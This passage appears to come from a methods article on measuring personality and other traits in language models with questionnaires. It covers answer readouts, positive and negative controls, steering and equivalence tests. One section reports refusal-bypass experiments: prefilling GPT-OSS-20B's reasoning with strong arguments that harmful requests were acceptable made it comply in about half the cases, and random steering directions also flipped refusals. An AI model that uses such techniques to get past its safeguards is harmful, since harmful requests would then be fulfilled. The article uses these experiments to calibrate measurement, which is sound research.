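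High probability mass on the answer options doesn't guarantee a meaningful score either. When Guo and colleagues put a space before each of the ratings 1 to 5 in another prompt, the mass on Qwen3-4B rose from 0.00001 to 0.99. But all five options now began with the same space token, so the first token could not separate them and every text got the same score. On a personality questionnaire, five equal probabilities give an expected value of 3.0 on every item, and any comparison between models will find no difference.

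An answer stem can also fail. After the repair, Mistral still had a mass below 0.5 on seven of 64 items, including one at 0.002. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, reports that supplying the start of the reply left Mistral-7B-Instruct with a mass below 0.0001 in every range tested. Researchers should measure the mass again after any repair, and separately for each model. If the base model has a mass of 0.95 and the fine-tuned model has 0.30, comparing their rescaled answers means comparing the base model's usual behaviour with something the fine-tuned model seldom does.

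### When the interface hides the probabilities

Many companies that host models return only text, without token probabilities. A researcher can still record the written option, draw repeated samples or code free-text answers. The mean of many samples at temperature 1 estimates the expected value, and the share of replies that contain no permitted option is a rough substitute for the probability that falls outside the permitted options.

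Some interfaces return only part of the distribution. In 2025, OpenAI's returned the 20 most probable tokens, according to *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025). The probability of an option outside that list is unknown, and studies handle this differently. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the top five tokens. If the total is below 0.90, it excludes the case from any analysis that needs the full distribution. It never fills in missing values.

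*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) instead estimates missing options from the leftover probability. If no option has a usable probability, it assigns them all the same probability. This fallback could produce a false null result, because a uniform distribution on a scale from 1 to 5 has a mean of 3.0, so models will look more alike the more often a study uses it.

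In September and October 2026, several providers began offering "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a rating scale and write no text. *Probable but Not Valid* tested these models but could compare the decision and text versions for only one model name, GPT-6 Luna. The correlations between items in the text version's answers had a correlation of 0.57 with those in human answers, compared with 0.34 for the decision version. The decision version also leaned much further towards agreement. However, the prompts differed, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both versions use the same weights, so a decision model's probabilities may not show how the chatbot with the same name would answer.

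A researcher can also ask a model to write out its probabilities. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) compared this with direct answers. The models answered six "check all that apply" survey questions as up to 500 personas, each with four demographic attributes. In one condition the persona ticked the options that applied, and in the other it gave every option a number from 0 to 100.

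Counting each option once for every model that answered the question gives 206 option-model pairs. With direct answers, 85 of these pairs were empty, meaning no persona chose the option, and with stated probabilities none were. The empty options weren't rare among people. In two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real respondents who had. If a study had compared emergency visits between young and old personas in those two models, the difference would have been exactly zero.

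Doudkin warns that the second count is zero "almost by construction". An average of numbers from 0 to 100 is zero only if every persona says zero, while a tick box is empty whenever nobody ticks it. The finding is therefore better evidence against direct answers than for stated probabilities. Doudkin's main comparison drops three questions whose respondents didn't match the target population, which leaves 66 of 128 slots empty under direct answers and still none under probabilities.

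Accuracy is a fairer test, but the results were mixed. When personas could tick any number of options, stated probabilities came closer to the real survey in all eight main comparisons, by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points. On a German question with a limit of two choices, they were less accurate for two of three models, by 10.5 and 20.5 points. Those two models' stated probabilities added up to 620 and 760 points, while the human answers added up to 192. Scaling the numbers to fit the limit reversed the result, but Doudkin chose that correction after seeing the problem.

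### One training run, two scorings

Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, had the same problem as the invented study, but with real data. They tested whether a small model trained on what a person has read will answer knowledge questions the way that person does. They gathered the web pages in the search histories of 515 people and chose 150 of those people. For each of the 150, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on top of the model Qwen3-0.6B. The participants had answered 36 four-option questions, and 138 of the 150 passed the control questions.

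The training took effect. Each adapter made its own person's unseen text easier to predict, by 0.380 nats per token on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It also fitted that text better than other people's text, by 0.107 nats. If the answers to the questions still showed no change, failed training would be an unlikely explanation.

However, the usual readout, which relies on the answer labels, would have missed knowledge that the adapters had. The adapters had learned from running text, which gives a model no practice in replying with A, B, C or D. Wigbels and colleagues built a control bank of artificial questions in which every answer appears equally often in every position. Label-based readouts were at chance (0.25) for the adapters, while scoring the content of the options gave an accuracy of 0.50 for the base model and 0.70 to 0.72 for the adapters.

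Wigbels and colleagues scored the content of each option in two ways. The first was the average log probability per token of the option's text. The second, their primary measure, was that average minus the same average after a neutral prompt, the German word for "Answer:". This is the mutual-information correction from the previous section, applied per token. The table shows how the results changed from the base model to the adapters.

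| Measure | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Top option matches the person's answer | +0.050 | −0.008 (not significant) |
| Log-loss on the person's answer | Improved by 0.248 nats | Improved by 0.079 nats |
| Model and person are both right or both wrong | +6.1 points | −3.3 points |

Without the correction, the adapters seem to answer more like their owners, but the correction removes the gain in matching answers. Wigbels and colleagues attribute the gain to generic wording, because some option texts are probable after almost any prompt and the adapters had changed those probabilities.

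The results on questions that people got wrong support the null. An adapter that had learned to answer like its owner should assign more probability to the owner's wrong answers. With the correction, the adapters instead lowered the probability of the wrong option the owner had chosen by 0.043, which was 0.017 more than they lowered the other two wrong options. Their match to the participants' answers, measured by log-loss, could still improve because they assigned more probability to correct answers and the participants usually answered correctly.

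A readout that returned only noise would also have produced a null, but accuracy of 0.70 or more on the control bank rules that out. That accuracy shows that the corrected readout follows the content of the options, but not that it would have detected a resemblance between a model and one particular person. The correction can also remove genuine preferences, as it did when Holtzman and colleagues applied it to science questions with stock phrases as answers. The null is therefore considerably more credible than the gain of 0.050, but a non-significant −0.008 doesn't by itself rule out every resemblance that would matter.

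### Do first-token and written answers still differ?

In 2024, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in *My Answer is C* that the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the answer the same model wrote out. One reason is that a written answer may begin with a phrase such as "My answer is", so the first token isn't the answer. The study tested instruction-tuned models that are now more than two years old, but researchers still cite the finding as a general objection to reading answers from first-token probabilities.

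More recent results vary with the model and the task. Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer questions about 240 passages each by choosing a letter. The models wrote a letter for 719 of the 720 passages, and the highest-scoring letter matched the written one every time. The same models' forecasts were unreadable in the other task. First-token readouts worked well when the prompt led directly to a letter and failed when it contained a competing instruction.

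Reading answers from fine-tuned models takes more care. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answer with and without a misleading hint. The answer they read from the first token disagreed with the written answer on up to a fifth of prompts. A mismatch of that size could hide a small effect of training, or could make one appear where there is none if the mismatch is more common after training than before.

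In the broadest comparison, Ahnert and colleagues collected 32 million simulated survey answers from ten open models, using eight ways of reading the answer. They presented the options in normal and reversed order, with and without letters. The table gives agreement across those formats as Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Readout | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
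|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Written choice, restricted to the options | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, coded by the same model | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Written answers were much more stable than token-based readouts, which also produced more invalid answers. This was especially true in models that write out their reasoning first, even though Ahnert and colleagues read the token only after the reasoning had ended.

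Stability and accuracy are different, and how much the reading method affected accuracy depended on the task. For predicting votes in the 2017 German election, restricted written choices raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives every option equal weight) by 0.24 over first-token probabilities. On seven attitude questions with five-point scales, the closest thing in the study to a personality questionnaire, they raised it by only 0.015, which was not significant. A study with an ordinary rating scale may lose little by reading first tokens, but it should check by generating written answers to the same prompts and reporting how often the two methods disagree for each model.

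The choice between the most probable option and the expected value doesn't always matter either. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model one student's answers to a questionnaire and had it predict that student's answers to others. The resulting correlations between scales were 1.44 times as strong as those among the students themselves with expected values, and 1.40 times as strong with the most probable option. This is only rough agreement from 50 students and one model, and the prompt used for the most probable option also left out the names of the questionnaires. But both methods support the conclusion that the model exaggerates the human correlations. The two methods are likely to agree when respondents differ enough to change the most probable option, which isn't the case for the two invented models.

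### A rule for disagreements

Researchers who choose a readout after seeing the scores can often get the result they prefer. The depression study's 880 raters all scored the same interviews, yet 16% of them reversed the sign of the small difference between women and men. Another comparison, in *Probable but Not Valid*, concerned a decision model called Jev. Its similarity to human respondents would have placed it 27th among 47 text-writing models with the rounded expected value and 5th with the most probable option. Its researchers recommend fixing and reporting the readout before scoring. For a study that may end in a null, that advice needs a few more steps:

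1. Before looking at any trait scores, name one primary readout and tie it to the claim. If the claim is about what users will see, use written answers at the temperature users get. If it is about whether training shifted a disposition, use the expected value, or repeated samples at temperature 1 when the probabilities are hidden.
2. Name a fallback, and state what would disqualify the primary readout. Suitable grounds are low valid-option mass, options that share a first token, frequent disagreement with written answers, or chance performance on control questions. None of these depends on whether the trait score moved.
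3. Run the other readouts as well and report all of them, including any that failed.
4. Take the verdict from the primary readout if it passes, and otherwise from the fallback. If another readout that passed gives a different result, narrow the claim to what the chosen readout measures, but don't switch.

Fixing the readout early sacrifices little performance. In the depression study, an automatic rule chose the configuration of each model that was most consistent across rewordings of the prompt. On new interviews, the rule beat a fixed configuration with neutral wording, digits and expected values in only five of 11 models, and the rule's average AUC was 0.004 lower.

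The plan should also cover the software. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that merging their adapters into the model's weights at reduced numerical precision changed the results of 48 of 51 trained models by more than a preset tolerance. Researchers who merge an adapter should therefore compare a sample of answers from before and after the merge.

Both results of the invented study are already known, so it is too late to choose a primary readout impartially. If the valid-option mass is high in both models, the study can report that training left the most probable answer at 4 and raised the trait estimate based on expected values by 0.29, but not that extraversion did not change. Testing the shift properly requires naming the expected value as the primary readout and giving both models a new set of items.

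## Showing that the instrument can detect the trait

Repeating the invented study with new items would not be enough to settle how to interpret its result. If the fine-tuned model again scored the same as the base model, it would still be unclear whether the questionnaire could detect a change in extraversion and whether the training had changed the model at all.

In a positive control, researchers deliberately change the trait to test whether the instrument's score changes with it. A manipulation check tests whether the intervention took effect. A study that reports a null result needs both, to rule out an insensitive instrument and a failed intervention.

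| | Positive control registers | Positive control does not register |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation check passes | The null is evidence about the trait, if the data are precise enough | Instrument failure |
| Manipulation check fails | The training was too weak to test the claim | Neither the training nor the instrument worked |

The manipulation check has to come from outside the questionnaire. The researchers could test whether the fine-tuned model assigns more probability than the base model to extraverted dialogue it hasn't seen, or ask people who don't know which model is which to rate the two models' conversations. If they used the questionnaire score as the check, they would have to treat every unchanged score as failed training, and could never find that successful training left the score unchanged.

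A study can check that its prompts took effect without checking that its outcome measure can detect a change. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) prompted three models to act as people who were high or low on one of six personality traits, and tested whether any of these personas made the models less biased. The prompts changed the models' self-reported traits, so the models had not simply ignored them. But the gap in tone between texts about different demographic groups changed detectably in only a small minority of 144 combinations of model, persona and subject area. The study compared each persona only with the model's default, which doesn't show how far the measured gap would narrow if a model really became fairer. Feng and colleagues sensibly limit their null result to light persona prompts, but the result also depends on a measure whose sensitivity to a real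 improvement is unknown.

### Planting the trait at several strengths

The simplest positive control is a prompt that gives the model the trait. Researchers can also plant a trait with example conversations, with further training, or by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. The procedure is the same in each case:

1. Keep the model, items, option order, readout and scoring rule that produced the null. A success on another model or in an easier format says little about the instrument in question.
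2. Plant the trait at several strengths, such as "slightly", "fairly" and "very extraverted", and plant its opposite too. The introverted prompts show whether the score can fall as well as rise.
3. Add matched negative controls, which are conditions of the same form and strength that have no bearing on extraversion. For a prompt, this could be a description of equal length about an unrelated subject.
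4. Decide in advance what counts as registering a dose. A reasonable rule is that the score must leave the range of the negative controls in the expected direction.
5. Report the weakest dose that meets the rule, and check that the stronger ones meet it too.
6. In a before-and-after study, repeat all of this on both models, because the training may have damaged the instrument in one of them.

Suppose the authors of the invented study do this with the base model and get these trait scores:

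| Prompt | Expected value | Most probable option |
|---|---|---|
| Three irrelevant prompts | 2.9 to 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Slightly extraverted | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Fairly extraverted | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Very extraverted | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The score based on the most probable option stays at 3.0 even when the prompt tells the model that it is very extraverted. With that prompt, option 4 is the most probable answer on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. On the forward-keyed items it has a probability of .51, and option 5 has the remaining .49. On the reverse-keyed items, such as "Prefer to be alone", it has only .35, while options 1 and 2 have .33 and .32. The model therefore puts .65 of its probability on disagreeing with the reverse-keyed items, but the score counts its answer as agreement. Because the score misses such a large change, it cannot support a claim that training had no effect.

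The expected value detects "fairly extraverted" but not "slightly extraverted". The fine-tuned model's score of 3.29 is also outside the range of scores from the irrelevant prompts, but those are a matched control only for other prompts. The matched control for training is a copy of the base model fine-tuned for the same number of steps on dialogue that isn't especially extraverted. If that copy also scored 3.29, the shift would be a side effect of fine-tuning itself.

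These doses can be ranked but have no units, because nobody knows how much extraversion the word "fairly" adds. They show whether the score responds to the trait. The minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest change in score the data could reveal, has to be calculated separately.

### What negative controls catch

A score that changes when researchers plant a trait might change just as much when they do something irrelevant. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example from research on why models refuse requests. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction associated with harmfulness had flipped 23% of its replies between complying and refusing, which suggested that the direction affected the decision. A later test added 20 random directions of the same length as negative controls. In that test, the harmfulness direction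 flipped no replies at either of two strengths, while the 95th percentile for the random directions was 61% of replies at one strength and 83% at the other. Flipped replies therefore did not show that the steering had anything to do with harm.

Negative controls also have to use the same dose as the steering being tested. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered each model along eight random directions as controls. At the highest dose, eight times the standard one, these random directions disturbed questionnaire answers five to nine times as much as at the standard dose. A high-dose effect that looks large next to standard-dose controls might therefore be no larger than the effect of a random direction at the same dose.

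Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions, on the intended side. The cut-off is high partly because eight directions give only a rough estimate of the spread. They chose this rule over a test against zero because they had measured each effect under 20 conditions, enough for such a test to detect a change of a fraction of a card in a card game.

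A negative control can also be a question that the planted trait shouldn't affect. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, simulated online societies of 100 agents, each a language model with an assigned Big Five personality, to see how personality affects political polarization. Prompts for extreme personalities contain stronger language, which might make a model answer everything more extremely. To check for this, the agents also gave opinions on a neutral topic. In the main model, the spread of opinion on that topic had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how extreme the political opinions were. In the replication model, the two were strongly associated, and Bin Tareaf concluded that this response style explained why one of the polarization measures failed to replicate there.

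Unrelated answers often do change. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a simulated user, such as attitude to risk, and tested whether the model's choices on something else changed, such as the colour of a phone case. Some of the influence remained even when the prompt said that the user had no colour preference. Across five open models and two pairs of attributes, the unrelated choice still shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of test situations with such "no preference" statements.

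Asking a model about an unrelated attribute is a poor substitute for measuring its choices. In simulated investment decisions, colour labels on the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 points, even though the models correctly reported that the user had no colour preference. Giving the unrelated attribute a definite value can also distort the measurement. Stating a colour preference stabilised the colour choices, but in Qwen3-32B one such statement reduced the effect of the risk description to 82% of its usual size.

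A personality study should give the model the other Big Five scales along with the extraversion items. Some change in the other scores is reasonable, since the traits are correlated in people too. But if prompting the model to be "very extraverted" raises agreeableness and conscientiousness as much as extraversion, the prompt may have made its answers more socially desirable in general, and the higher extraversion score is weak evidence that the questionnaire can detect extraversion.

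### The calibration ladder

Reblitz-Richardson arranges these comparisons in a ladder for researchers to build before they report that a model lacks a property. Its four levels are a floor, a matched null, the measurement under study and a positive band. The matched null is the range of results from suitable random inputs, and the positive band is the range from cases known to have the property.

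Reblitz-Richardson scored directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's activations from 0 to 1 by how far each lies within the set of directions associated with moral content, measuring just before the model begins its reply. Directions known to be moral, each tested against a set that excluded it, scored only 0.40 to 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions matched to the model's activations was 0.557. Because the score didn't distinguish known moral directions from random ones at that position, a low score there for the model's refusal direction would not be evidence that refusal has nothing to do with morality.

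On a questionnaire, the floor could be the difference between two runs of the unchanged base model. The matched null would be the range of changes produced by irrelevant prompts or neutral fine-tuning, and the positive band would be the range produced by planted extraversion. If the positive band isn't above the matched null, the questionnaire can't support a null result, however precisely the researchers measured the fine-tuned model. The most-probable-option score in the invented study fails this test because it was 3.0 for every planted and irrelevant prompt.

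The rule to verify the controls again in each new setting also applies to questionnaires. In Reblitz-Richardson's example, the moral directions did stand out from random ones at other positions in the same model. A questionnaire that passes in English with numbered options may fail in another language or with lettered options. The paper's numerical thresholds don't transfer, because they concern the geometry of activations. Its positive cases are also easier to obtain, because they are directions extracted from labelled moral content, whereas a personality study has to create a more extraverted model and then argue that it succeeded.

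The paper also tests its method on a second outcome, which helps when the first is stuck at its limit. Swapping internal activations between matched requests moved Llama-3.1-8B's moral judgements consistently, so the method worked even though it changed the refusal measure erratically. The model was already refusing 83% to 100% of the requests, which left the refusal measure little room to respond. Similarly, if training in a personality study doesn't change extraversion scores but does change another outcome it should affect, this suggests that the extraversion scale has hit a ceiling or can't detect the change.

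Testing an intervention at only one strength can also be misleading. Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an argument that a harmful request was acceptable, and the model still refused in all seven cases, so its refusals looked irreversible. A later series varied the strength of the arguments, and strong ones made the model comply with six of ten requests it had otherwise refused, and with five of ten in a replication.

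All of this comes from one research programme on four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of them. Reblitz-Richardson points out that we can't tell from the errors caught how many were missed. The reasoning behind the ladder is convincing without a lot of evidence, but the specific cut-offs need testing elsewhere.

### Checking assigned personalities with a questionnaire

Assigning personalities to a model and then checking them with a questionnaire is close to running a graded positive control. Bin Tareaf described each trait in the prompt at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Before the simulations, the model filled in a 120-item Big Five inventory as each of the personas in the main experiment. Bin Tareaf had decided to proceed only if the intended and measured levels had a rank correlation of at least 0.60. The average correlation was 0.93, ranging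 from 0.89 for openness to 0.96 for neuroticism.

A rank correlation shows whether scores follow the intended order, but not how far apart they are. One model's agreeableness scores put nine persona configurations in almost the intended order (rank correlation 0.96), but its scores at the highest and lowest intended levels differed by only 0.71 points on a five-point scale. Bin Tareaf then also required a difference of at least one point between those levels for each trait that the experiment varied, and left the two models that failed the validation out of the main conclusions.

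Bin Tareaf reports adding this rule after seeing the problem, and defends it because it uses only questionnaire answers and applies to every model. The rule also fits the excluded model's behaviour, since assigned personalities changed its simulated societies about a tenth as much as those of any admitted model. But excluding this model also removes a case in which personality had little effect. The study's conclusions therefore apply to models that take on assigned personalities strongly.

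The gap of 0.71 points could mean that the prompts had hardly changed the model, or that the questionnaire had compressed a larger change. The gap alone can't show which, because using it to test either the prompts or the questionnaire assumes that the other works. The unresponsive societies suggest that the prompts had hardly changed the model. Bin Tareaf also scored the agents' public posts for the assigned traits, which is a better manipulation check than the questionnaire for a study of what agents do.

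Feng and colleagues ran a simpler version, with high, default and low prompts for each of the six traits in the HEXACO model (rough equivalents of the Big Five, plus honesty-humility). GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered a 100-item questionnaire. They report that, as expected, scores on every trait were highest with the high prompt and lowest with the low prompt in all three models.

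In one of those steps, the prompt for high conscientiousness raised Llama's score by only 0.008 human standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.264 to 0.291. Feng and colleagues excluded this step from a later analysis because it was below their minimum of 0.05. This result could occur because Llama's default score was already near the top or because the model didn't follow the prompt. Either way, anyone using this questionnaire to study whether training raises Llama's conscientiousness would need to solve the problem before reporting a null.

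Feng and colleagues warn that prompting a model to change one trait at a time shows "legibility, not fidelity". A model can recognise the trait in the prompt and give matching answers without having anything organised like human personality. They tested this by comparing how the six traits correlate in each model's answers and in human answers. The model and human patterns correlated at 0.432 for DeepSeek and only 0.056 for Llama, while the patterns from separate groups of people correlated at 0.558. Llama followed nearly all the single-trait prompts, but its traits did not vary together as people's do.

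A positive control based on a persona prompt has the same limitation. It can show that the score changes when a model describes itself as extraverted, but not that the questionnaire detects whatever training on extraverted dialogue changes in a model.

### Moving self-report and behaviour separately

The steering study by Kocielnik and colleagues shows how much this limitation can matter and how good design can strengthen a null result despite it. The team had earlier found almost no correlation between models' Big Five scores and their behaviour, possibly because questionnaires and task prompts put the models in different states. The new study therefore steered the model's internal state in the same way in both settings and tested whether self-report and behaviour changed together.

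The study used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two questionnaires, a 44-item Big Five inventory scored for its known relation to risk-taking and a 30-item scale about specific risky activities. In the card task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that each safe card earned points and a loss card ended the round with a penalty. In the balloon task, it chose how many times to pump a balloon, earning money with each pump but losing all of it if the balloon burst. The behavioural score was the log-odds of choosing more than half the maximum.

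A steering direction is usually the average difference in activations between two contrasting conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues derived some of theirs from descriptions of people, either as risk-takers or in broader Big Five terms that never mention risk. Others came from instructions about the task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". The rest used no text about risk and contrasted game boards on which the model itself had chosen high and low numbers. A cell is a test of one method on one model and one outcome, and effects are given in standard deviations of the random directions.

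| Source of the direction | Self-report | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | Registered in 31 of 40 cells; medians 6.6 (risk traits) and 8.9 (Big Five) | Registered in 0 of 40 cells; medians 0.7 and 0.4 |
| Task instructions | Registered in 24 of 32 cells | Registered in 11 of 16 cells; median 6.2 |
| The model's own choices | Median 1.8, inside the control range | Registered in 16 of 16 cells; median 42.1 |

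The 0 of 40 result would be hard to interpret on its own, because the steering might have been too weak or the games might have been unable to register its effect. But the same trait directions changed self-report in 31 of 40 cells, which serves as a manipulation check, and the own-choice directions changed behaviour in all 16, which serves as a positive control for the games. The same reasoning applies to the own-choice directions' null result on self-report, since trait steering shows that questionnaire scores could change.

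The manipulation check is partly circular, because some trait directions came from descriptions that resemble items on the risk questionnaire. But circularity can't explain the whole effect, because the Big Five directions came from text without any risk vocabulary and still shifted scores on the risk questionnaire by a median of 8.8.

The positive control has a more serious weakness. Own-choice steering kept only 7% of its effect when Kocielnik and colleagues tried it on the other game. One direction taken from the balloon task, for example, shifted balloon choices by 1.63 in log-odds and card choices by 0.03. The steering shows that the scores can move, but its effect looks specific to each game. A better positive control for a general disposition would make the model take more risks in both games at once.

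Much of the effect of task instructions on behaviour came from superficial cues, especially words about quantity. This weakens what would have been the most useful control in the study, since the instructions appeared to move both self-report and behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 such cues from the steering directions, the behavioural effect of task instructions fell to 32% of its original size, compared with 74% for own-choice steering. A direction that makes a model name larger numbers will appear to increase risk-taking in any game where the larger number is the riskier choice.

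The balloon task is also weak evidence because the models rarely answered with just a number, and its valid-option mass was only 0.04. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that comparisons within the task are unaffected because this share was stable, but stability doesn't show that the rescaled numbers describe what the model would do. The card task is safer to rely on because its valid-option mass was 0.98. The pattern also holds there, since trait steering registered in none of 20 cells and own-choice steering registered in all eight.

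Stronger doses mostly didn't change the null result. Up to eight times the standard dose, the average effect of trait steering on behaviour never exceeded 1.3 control standard deviations. At three times the standard dose and above, a few individual cells moved towards risk, all but one of them on the balloon task. On the card task, Qwen became more cautious under some trait directions. Kocielnik and colleagues call these side effects, and they warn that finding no trend with dose doesn't show that there is none. Very strong steering also pushed behaviour close to the limits of the games. The own-choice effect peaked at three times the standard dose and was smaller at eight times, where half the conditions were within two cards or pumps of the minimum or maximum.

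The null result applies only to steering. When Kocielnik and colleagues prompted the models with the same trait descriptions, behaviour shifted towards risk in all 12 combinations of model and description, though always by less than self-report did on their log-odds scale. Steering was a much weaker intervention than prompting. For the thrill-seeking description, steering at the standard dose had about 6% of the prompt's effect on self-report and about 1% of its effect on behaviour.

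A manipulation check should measure the kind of outcome that the claim concerns. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction that moves behaviour with the reverse of a direction that moves self-report, behaviour and self-report moved in opposite ways in 77% of cases, compared with 8.5% without the reversal. If researchers claim that training changed what a model does, a change in how it describes itself is not adequate evidence that the training worked.

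### Is an explicit persona prompt too easy?

Telling a model it is very extraverted and then asking whether it makes friends easily is partly a test of reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about their own tests, which a model can pass by choosing whatever option the prompt says the user prefers. In the steering study, the thrill-seeking prompt also had about 17 times as much effect on self-report as the standard dose of steering derived from the same text. A questionnaire could detect the prompt's effect easily and miss the weaker effect of steering.

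Explicitly prompting a model to show a trait is an easy test for an instrument, but a failure is still informative. In the invented study, the most probable option doesn't change when the model is prompted to be "very extraverted", so there is no reason to expect it to change after a modest amount of training. Llama's result for high conscientiousness shows that explicit prompts sometimes fail to change scores on a real questionnaire. The test takes little effort, and a failure saves researchers from interpreting a null result that the instrument would have produced anyway.

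A pass supports a null only for changes at least as easy to detect as the planted one. Planting the trait at weaker doses helps extend the test to subtler changes. So does planting it indirectly, for example by describing someone who fills every weekend with parties, without mentioning extraversion or using wording from the items. The Big Five directions that shifted scores on the risk questionnaire are a real example of an indirect plant.

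The closest match to the invented study would be a set of copies fine-tuned on different proportions of extraverted dialogue. The researchers would need independent evidence, such as blind ratings of conversations, that the copies had become more extraverted. Otherwise they would be assuming the effect they want to test. If the ratings rose with the proportion of extraverted dialogue but the questionnaire score did not, they should conclude that self-report did not reflect the change in conversation, not that extraversion had stayed the same.

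If persona prompts are the only control available, the researchers should state the result relative to them. In the invented study, training raised the expected-value score by 0.29, while the "fairly extraverted" prompt raised it by 0.5. The researchers can report that training moved self-reported extraversion less than that prompt did, which is a much narrower claim than that training had no effect.

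## Testing whether the effect is small enough to call absent

Suppose the invented study also measured conscientiousness, and this time it passed every earlier check: the answers spread over the options, the response bias was small, the positive control produced a detectable effect, and separate evidence showed that the training had changed the model. The authors gave both models the questionnaire under 20 differently worded prompts. For each wording, they subtracted the base model's trait score from the fine-tuned model's. The 20 differences have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A paired t-test gives p = .56, and the authors want to report that training on extraverted dialogue did not affect conscientiousness.

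### Why p above .05 is not enough

The p-value is the probability of a mean difference at least this far from zero if the true difference is zero. A high value means the data are unsurprising on that assumption, but they might be just as unsurprising if the true difference were 0.10. If the study had used only five wordings and got the same mean and standard deviation, the p-value would have been .78, which looks like better evidence of no effect even though it comes from a quarter of the data.

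Researchers very often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. As *Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* points out, a non-significant p-value isn't evidence for the null at any sample size, because it doesn't compare how well the null and the alternative explain the data.

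### Two one-sided tests

No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a test can show that it is smaller than some stated amount. The usual equivalence test, the two one-sided tests procedure, works like this:

1. Before seeing the data, fix the smallest effect of interest, Δ. True differences between −Δ and Δ count as too small to matter.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is −Δ or lower.
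3. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is Δ or higher.
4. Claim equivalence only if the data reject both hypotheses, usually at the 5% level.

With *n* wordings, a mean difference *D* and a standard deviation of the differences *s*, the test statistics are

t_L = (D + Δ) / (s/√n)  and  t_U = (D − Δ) / (s/√n)

The invented study had fixed Δ at 0.20. The standard error is 0.30/√20 = 0.067, so the statistics are 3.58 and −2.39, with one-sided p-values of .001 and .014. Both hypotheses are rejected, so the result is a supported null.

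A researcher can reach the same decision by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided at the 5% level.

| Wordings | Mean difference | 90% interval | Larger of the two p-values | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.16 | .014 | Supported null |
| 5 | 0.04 | −0.25 to 0.33 | .15 | Inconclusive |

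A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 200 wordings, a mean difference of 0.06 would have a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.10. Researchers should then report that training did change conscientiousness, but by less than the amount they had said would matter.

Suppose the readout had collapsed and both models chose 4 on every item under every wording. All 20 differences would be 0, so the interval would run from 0 to 0 and fit inside any margin. The study would pass the equivalence test without having measured conscientiousness. The test uses only the scores and can't detect this failure, which is why the instrument checks come first.

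### Justifying the smallest effect of interest

The conclusion depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.15, the result from the same 20 wordings would be inconclusive, because the interval extends to 0.16. A study therefore needs to fix its margin in advance and justify it.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest identifying the smallest difference that would still support the theory or change a decision. In one of their examples, a drug halves a muscle's force, perhaps by making the muscle more acidic. If earlier work suggests that this loss of force would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, a researcher could set the margin at 0.1. A result inside that margin would count against acidity as a sufficient explanation.

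Another approach is to find the smallest difference that people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, the change at which patients with back pain start to say they feel "slightly better" rather than the same. For a language model, researchers could show users conversations from pairs of models whose conscientiousness scores differ by known amounts, and find the smallest difference that the users reliably detect. The figure of 0.20 in the invented study could have come from this method.

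This only works if questionnaire scores track behaviour, and the evidence for that is weak. If they don't, the margin can only describe self-report. Researchers might then, for example, set the margin at the score shift produced by the weakest persona prompt whose effect they consider worth knowing about, and limit their claim to self-report.

When a null result contradicts an earlier finding, researchers can base the margin on the earlier study. The "small telescopes" approach sets it at the effect size that the earlier study had only a 33% chance of detecting. Lakens applies this approach to a study with 21 people per group, which found that exposure to organic food made moral judgements harsher. A replication with 184 people found a difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale and could reject differences above 0.384. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* explains that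 such a result doesn't rule out an effect, but any effect is probably so small that the original study had at most a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

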